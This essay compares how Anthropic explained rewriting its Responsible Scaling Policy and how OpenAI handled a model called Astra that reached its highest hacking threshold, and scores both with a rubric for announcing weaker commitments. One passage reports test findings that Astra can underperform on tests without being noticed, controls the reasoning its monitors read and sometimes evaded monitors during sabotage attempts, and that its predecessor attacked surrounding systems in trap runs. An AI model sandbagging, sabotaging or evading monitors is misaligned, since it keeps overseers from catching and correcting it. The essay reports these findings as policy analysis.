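In the last version of its policy before the rewrite, Anthropic committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces that sentence with a two-column table of safeguards. One column lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections against biological weapons. The other lists what Anthropic thinks every leading developer should do, which it says it cannot commit to doing on its own.

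The company still promises to delay development in two situations, which Anthropic sets out in an appendix. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case that the risk is under control, and Anthropic cannot yet match them.

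Neither covers a close race with one careless competitor, where the old promise would have mattered most. Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them only if rivals do the same or fall well behind.

The rewrite also added three requirements. Anthropic must publish a roadmap of safety goals. It does not have to stop if it misses one, but it says it will try not to make a goal easier just because it cannot reach it. It must also publish regular risk reports. An outside reviewer must examine any report that covers a highly capable model and is redacted so heavily that outsiders could not judge Anthropic's conclusions.

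Sorting the altered clauses one by one gives a more mixed picture than either the company's friends or its critics tend to describe:

| Change in version 3.0 | Class | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| No more promise to stop if safeguards are inadequate | Removal of a core commitment | A lone pause could put the least careful companies in front |
| Security against government-backed thieves becomes an industry recommendation | Weakening | The hardest safeguards may be impossible for one company |
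| No separate threshold for a model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Weakening | A general remark that thresholds had proved ambiguous |
| Nuclear and radiological risks left out | Weakening | None |
| Hacking no longer listed for assessment | Weakening | None |
| New category for sabotage by AI systems | Tightening | Little needed |
| Roadmap and risk reports | Tightening | To keep pressure on staff and inform the public |

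The change in the third row is easy to miss. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had made the risk acceptable if a model could fully automate the work of a junior, remote-only researcher at the company. Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Even at that threshold, Anthropic no longer promises to write the case, though it recommends that the industry do so.

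Williams and Freund noticed that Anthropic did not explain why it had removed nuclear, radiological and hacking risks from its policy. They guess that the company no longer expects these risks to cause a catastrophe. Six months later OpenAI concluded that one of its models had reached OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking, so Anthropic needed to explain at least the removal of hacking. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, and the company hadn't stopped working on them. But the announcement of version 3.0 doesn't mention any of the removals, and if raters scored them separately from the promise to pause, the removals would fail on the first question of the rubric.

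### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic is frank about what its old policy failed to do. In 2023 the company hoped that the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards and that other companies would copy it, and it thinks both largely happened. It also hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade rivals and governments to act, and that governments would be ready to help by the time the hardest safeguards were due. Those hopes failed, and Anthropic gives three explanations.

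The thresholds turned out to be blurry. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A company in this position has a weak case for asking everyone else to stop.

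The second is politics. The US government had come to favour competitiveness and growth, and federal action on AI safety had moved slowly.

The third is that one company may be unable to build the hardest safeguards. Anthropic quotes a RAND report, which says that the highest of its security levels, the fifth, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. But the security standard that Anthropic turned into a recommendation is RAND's fourth level. The quotation shows that Anthropic could not have kept a promise to reach the fifth level, but not whether it could have reached the fourth.

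The main reason in the policy is the danger of pausing alone while careless rivals carry on. To its credit, Anthropic admits that "this situation has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore withdrew its promise because of a forecast. That can be reasonable, but Anthropic did not say how long a pause it had in mind, how far behind it would fall, or which rivals it expected to carry on with weaker protections.

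Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a longer account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, and the first goal he lists for them is to create "forcing functions". A company that has declared it unsafe to train a model without certain safeguards has a powerful motive to build them in time. Anthropic now wants the roadmap to create the same urgency. It may, but missing a public goal would embarrass the company, while lacking the required safeguards under the old policy would in theory have stopped its main business.

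Anthropic adds nothing to these reasons in its changelog, where it calls version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. The entry for version 2.2 includes a paragraph of argument, though that version only excluded more kinds of insider from one security standard.

### A broken promise or a permitted revision?

Anthropic responds to the charge that it broke its word by saying it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. It calls the policy a "living document" in both the announcement and the new text, and the 2024 version had an escape clause about rivals with weaker safeguards.

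Mowshowitz was not satisfied. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and asks how far the company broke its promises. He also points out that Karnofsky, who now thinks specific commitments were a mistake, was not at Anthropic when the company made them. The most serious complaint is that people had made major decisions, such as where to work, because of the policy. Others dispute that the commitment was ever as conditional as the company now suggests.

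The escape clause is only a partial defense for Anthropic. It shows that the promise was not absolute, but Anthropic did not say in February that any rival had met the clause's conditions. The company deleted the promise instead of invoking the clause, so the clause cannot be the reason for the deletion.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, as it appeared on the forum LessWrong, includes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran critic of AI development, that if he had ever had the slightest faith in the policy, "I'd probably feel pretty betrayed right now". By his own account he had none, so he has no reliance interest. A reader asked whether anyone could find where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty beforehand. People who say they did trust the policy could likewise be asked for evidence that they trusted it at the time. Anyone who takes a job or turns down an investment because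 of a safety policy would be wise to put that reason in writing when they make the decision.

The dispute continued in October. Nathan Calvin of Encode listed version 3 among his complaints about Anthropic because it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". Amodei replied, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the company needed the flexibility. He also listed things Anthropic had done for safety at real commercial cost, including applying strict biology filters, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

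That record is a reason to trust Anthropic's intentions, but it does little to explain this change, because flexibility is a reason for deleting any promise. The reasons Anthropic gave in February were better than the one Amodei gave in October.

Williams and Freund ultimately sided with Anthropic, with reservations. They think the company could have promised more without depending on its rivals. It could, with little burden to itself, have committed to minimum staffing or spending on the goals in its roadmap, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability.

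### Marking the explanation

Nobody disputes that Anthropic changed its policy. The change affects, for example, a model with inadequate safeguards at a time when rivals are careless but have not passed any of Anthropic's thresholds. Before February 24, the company had promised not to train or release such a model. Afterwards it could do both if the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approved a risk report that relied heavily on what rivals were doing.

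On **admission**, a rater who reads the policy will probably give full marks, because Anthropic writes in it that its approach "represents a change from our previous RSP" and describes the old commitment fairly. A rater who reads only the announcement will give a lower mark, because the word "pause" does not appear in it. One more sentence in the announcement would have fixed this: "We no longer promise to stop training or releasing models when our safeguards fall short."

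On **timing**, Anthropic earns one point out of two because it published the policy on the day it took effect. The proposed standard would have required 60 days' notice and an answer on whether any model awaiting release would have breached the old rules. Anthropic said it was acting before it reached the higher levels, but also said that some models had "clearly approached" its thresholds and that it could not rule out that they had passed them. An outside evaluator could have checked whether any unreleased model was close to being able to do a junior researcher's job when Anthropic removed that threshold.

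The **reasons** fully meet the standard because they are specific and concern catastrophic risk. The **evidence** falls short because the argument depends mostly on the forecast about rivals, and Anthropic offered nothing to support it. Anyone can look up the RAND report or the state of federal policy.

Raters could easily disagree about **earlier findings**. Anthropic reviewed its hopes from 2023 and said which had failed, which few companies do. But it had once thought a model able to replace a junior researcher was dangerous enough to need a written case, and it did not say why it no longer did.

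Raters could also disagree about **narrower changes**. Anthropic considered keeping the old structure and defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply. It rightly rejected that option because it would have defeated the policy's purpose. It did not discuss a promise to pause for a limited time. Such a promise looks more important since November 30, when Amodei announced the training delay and the pause in general releases. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", so he must regard a short delay as different. Anthropic could have drawn the same distinction in February and kept a promise to delay for, say, up to two months. Raters should not penalise the company for failing to foresee November, but a temporary pause was already an obvious option in February.

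**Reliance** gets nothing. Neither the announcement nor the policy mentions people who had made plans because of the old promise.

On **reversal**, Anthropic comes close to stating what would bring the old commitment back by describing two situations in which it still promises to delay. If every serious competitor could show that it had the risk under control, Anthropic would have to match them or wait. A strict rater would object that Anthropic, by its own admission, will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

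### Was competition the real reason?

The rubric has no row for pretext, so a reviewer should address it in the notes. Anthropic's executives gave the same reason in different places. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Kaplan was blunter than the policy, but the two accounts agree.

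The date raised suspicions. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over the company's ban on using Claude for mass surveillance or for weapons without human oversight, according to a news report reposted by The Greek Courier (2026). Amodei met the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, on the Tuesday the new policy took effect.

This is weak evidence of a hidden motive. The ban was in Anthropic's usage policy, which the rewrite did not change, so dropping the promise to pause gave the Pentagon nothing it was asking for. Anthropic's archive of roadmap goals also shows that it had set at least one of them by February 19, five days before the meeting, so the rewrite was not a hurried response to the meeting. The dispute may have influenced how much help the company expected from Washington. If so, that would support one of its published reasons.

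### Versions 3.2 to 3.4

Anthropic kept revising the policy after February. In April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to order an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. This clearly tightened the policy and partly addresses Williams and Freund's complaint that outside review happened only under narrow conditions.

Version 3.3, from May, is harder to classify because a single definition became stricter in one way and looser in another. The table compares the thresholds for new biological and chemical weapons.

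| | Version 3.0 | From version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| How much the model must help | "Significantly help" a team with moderate resources and expert support | Replace a world-leading specialist, so that a well-funded team could do the whole job without recruiting one |
| How bad the weapon must be | Far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | As bad as COVID-19, or worse |

A model that greatly speeds up a team's work on an extremely deadly virus but cannot replace the specialist could have met the old threshold, but it does not meet the new one. The new threshold does cover a model that can replace the specialist for a virus about as deadly as COVID-19, which the old threshold did not cover. Stating these two changes would have been more useful than the vague phrase in Anthropic's changelog. Under the proposed standard, the first change would have made the revision a weakening, which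 requires 30 days' notice. Anthropic described the new threshold again in its August risk report, almost three months after adopting it.

In July, Anthropic clarified in version 3.4 that its threshold for automated research requires the overall pace of AI progress to double. Suppose progress would have slowed to 40% of its usual pace because researchers were running out of easy ideas, but AI tools brought it back to 100%. Progress would be two and a half times as fast as it would have been without the tools, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic explained that progress would continue steadily if the tools kept offsetting the slowdown, and it wants the threshold to mark the point where progress takes off.

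That is a proper reason, and Anthropic states the question and the answer plainly in the changelog. But it leaves out how much else depends on this definition. Crossing the threshold makes a model "highly capable", and that term determines when Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted report and when it must consider delaying development. Narrowing the definition therefore narrows three other promises whose wording stayed the same.

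### OpenAI's August

OpenAI's case began in July 2026 with the breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the breach | Stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking |
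| August 18 | Described new safeguards, said its largest planned training run was on hold, and promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Announced that Astra did meet the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.)

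A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. In one expert-led test, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file. In another, it came across and used two unknown flaws, which OpenAI then had to report to the software's maintainers.

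OpenAI was quick to tell the public. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached its conclusion only the night before. It had also imposed its strictest security on Astra as a precaution, more than three weeks before it was sure the model needed it.

Most of the changes made OpenAI's practice stricter. Before August, it mainly monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous. It then extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model of a certain capability used tools. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

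### Did OpenAI follow the framework it had?

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it departed slightly from this, pausing only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules and continuing the rest. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" development until the right safeguards were in place.

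This may have been full compliance. If OpenAI had specified the safeguards by August 7, it was free to continue any work that met them. If it was still working them out on August 18, it should arguably have stopped everything. OpenAI did not announce when it specified the safeguards, and outsiders can't infer the date from its list of measures, because it was adding to that list week by week.

In the terms used earlier, OpenAI was mostly filling a gap. The framework had required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a Critical model, but it didn't specify what those were for hacking, and Astra was the first model for which the question arose. The problem is that a company filling a gap while a model awaits release may set the standard at a level the model can meet.

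Astra's results look good. In a test of attempts to trick the model into helping with an attack, it refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. The predecessor tried to in 56% of simulated runs, and Astra never did. But OpenAI gave no pass mark for any of these tests, so readers can't tell whether refusing 85% of requests would have been enough. The 2023 framework's limit of "medium" would have given them something to compare the results with. Much now depends on the people who judge the safeguards.

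In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, OpenAI was candid about the worst news, which was that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. The model has more control over the written reasoning that the monitors read. It could do badly on a test without being noticed when researchers told it to, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during attempts at sabotage. Sixteen days earlier, OpenAI had named monitoring as one of its three main safeguards. OpenAI released Astra anyway because the model had behaved better than its predecessor when nobody told it to evade the monitors, and because the company had found no sign of hidden messages in the model's reasoning. OpenAI gave readers the facts they need to dispute that decision.

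They had very little time, however. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that on September 1 the company said the model was "coming soon" and declined to give a date. The company released it two days later.

### Where is the new framework?

Reporters, including Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described the August announcement as a rewrite, though OpenAI's own word was "evolve". The company said it would bring the new safeguards together across training and release, but gave no date.

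OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that companies should be required to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and says OpenAI is "working on a framework to codify these practices". *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes stronger barriers around OpenAI's training systems. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers the whole process from research to release. But OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, listed no new Preparedness Framework between October 7 and November 9, and none seems to have appeared since, so the April 2025 version is apparently still in force.

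It is also unclear who is writing the replacement. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A change statement naming the people who proposed and approved the new framework would help clear this up.

### When practice moves before the text

A company that discovers a danger should act without waiting for its lawyers to finish a document. If OpenAI had waited for the new framework before changing its monitoring, it would have run more of its training unmonitored for months.

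If the company never writes the stricter practice into the policy text, it can later drop the practice without a policy change, and nobody will be able to point to a broken rule. OpenAI wrote in August that it "now require[s]" stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A reader in December cannot tell whether this was a lasting rule or a temporary response to that summer's problems.

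So when a company in OpenAI's position announces the new practice, it should say which measures are temporary and when they end. It should treat the others as part of its policy from that day, so dropping one counts as a weakening and needs a change statement. It should also give a date by which it will update the written policy to match. Ninety days seems reasonable for a document that OpenAI had already revised once, which would have made its new framework due in mid-November.

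This could make companies reluctant to mention a new safeguard until they are sure of it. Letting them call a measure temporary mostly solves this problem, since a company that wants to experiment for two months can say so.

Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with its latest risk report or to report any noteworthy departure, usually in the next one. That is more than OpenAI promises. But risk reports can be six months apart, which is much too long to wait when a practice has become looser, though fine when it has become stricter. A company whose practice becomes looser than its written policy has broken that policy. It should change the text before loosening the practice, or use the emergency procedure if lives are at stake.

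### One rewrite in two directions

OpenAI's new framework will probably tighten some rules and loosen others, as most rewrites do. Suppose it requires a written safety case before every large training run, and in exchange drops the promise to stop work on a Critical model until adequate safeguards exist. OpenAI might argue that the safety case serves the same purpose better.

It could be right. But under the old promise, the company stops automatically, while under a safety case it stops only if someone at OpenAI decides the case is not good enough. The company should therefore announce the two changes separately. It could start using safety cases at once and keep the promise to stop in force for 60 days to give people time to object. Following both rules during that period would be inconvenient, but it would also show whether the safety cases stop anything that the old rule would have stopped.

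A company may say that it can't separate the parts because it agreed to one in return for the other. That is a fair account of how it reached the decision and belongs in the statement, but a reader who relied on the old rule can't learn from it what they have lost.

### The two cases on the same rubric

The rubric is for policies that a company has weakened, but OpenAI's changes in August mostly strengthened its policies. Its scores here are therefore a trial run, showing how its announcements from August 7 to September 3 would have rated if the company had been relaxing its rules. Rater A reads the announcements generously and Rater B reads them strictly.

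| Question | Anthropic, A | Anthropic, B | OpenAI, A | OpenAI, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Timing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reasons | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Evidence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier findings | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Narrower change | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reliance | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Reversal | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 10 | 7 |

OpenAI loses points on timing because by August 18 it was describing changes it had already made. Rater A gives it one point for the prompt notice of August 7. On the admission criterion, OpenAI said clearly what its monitoring used to cover, but not which parts of the framework it meant to replace.

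OpenAI does better than Anthropic on reliance. It warned customers that the new monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to hacking, and told them what would happen when they did. It also said security researchers would get Astra's most advanced hacking abilities in stages, starting with a small group of testers. Rater B takes off a point because OpenAI did not say when the rest could expect access.

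Both raters scored Anthropic higher, even though it gave up its central promise and OpenAI added safeguards. Anthropic had more to explain and explained more of it. Someone who cares mainly about the danger might well prefer what OpenAI did in August, and the rubric gives no grounds for objecting. Anthropic's lead also depends on scoring only the promise to pause, since the removal of nuclear and hacking risks from its policy would fail outright.

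Rater A scores Anthropic four points higher than Rater B and gives the higher score every time they disagree. Part of the gap arises because they didn't settle beforehand, as they should have, whether a company gets credit for admitting something in a 20-page policy but not in the announcement. The proposed standard would require the announcement to state the effect of the change in one plain sentence at the top, so Rater B's reading is better.
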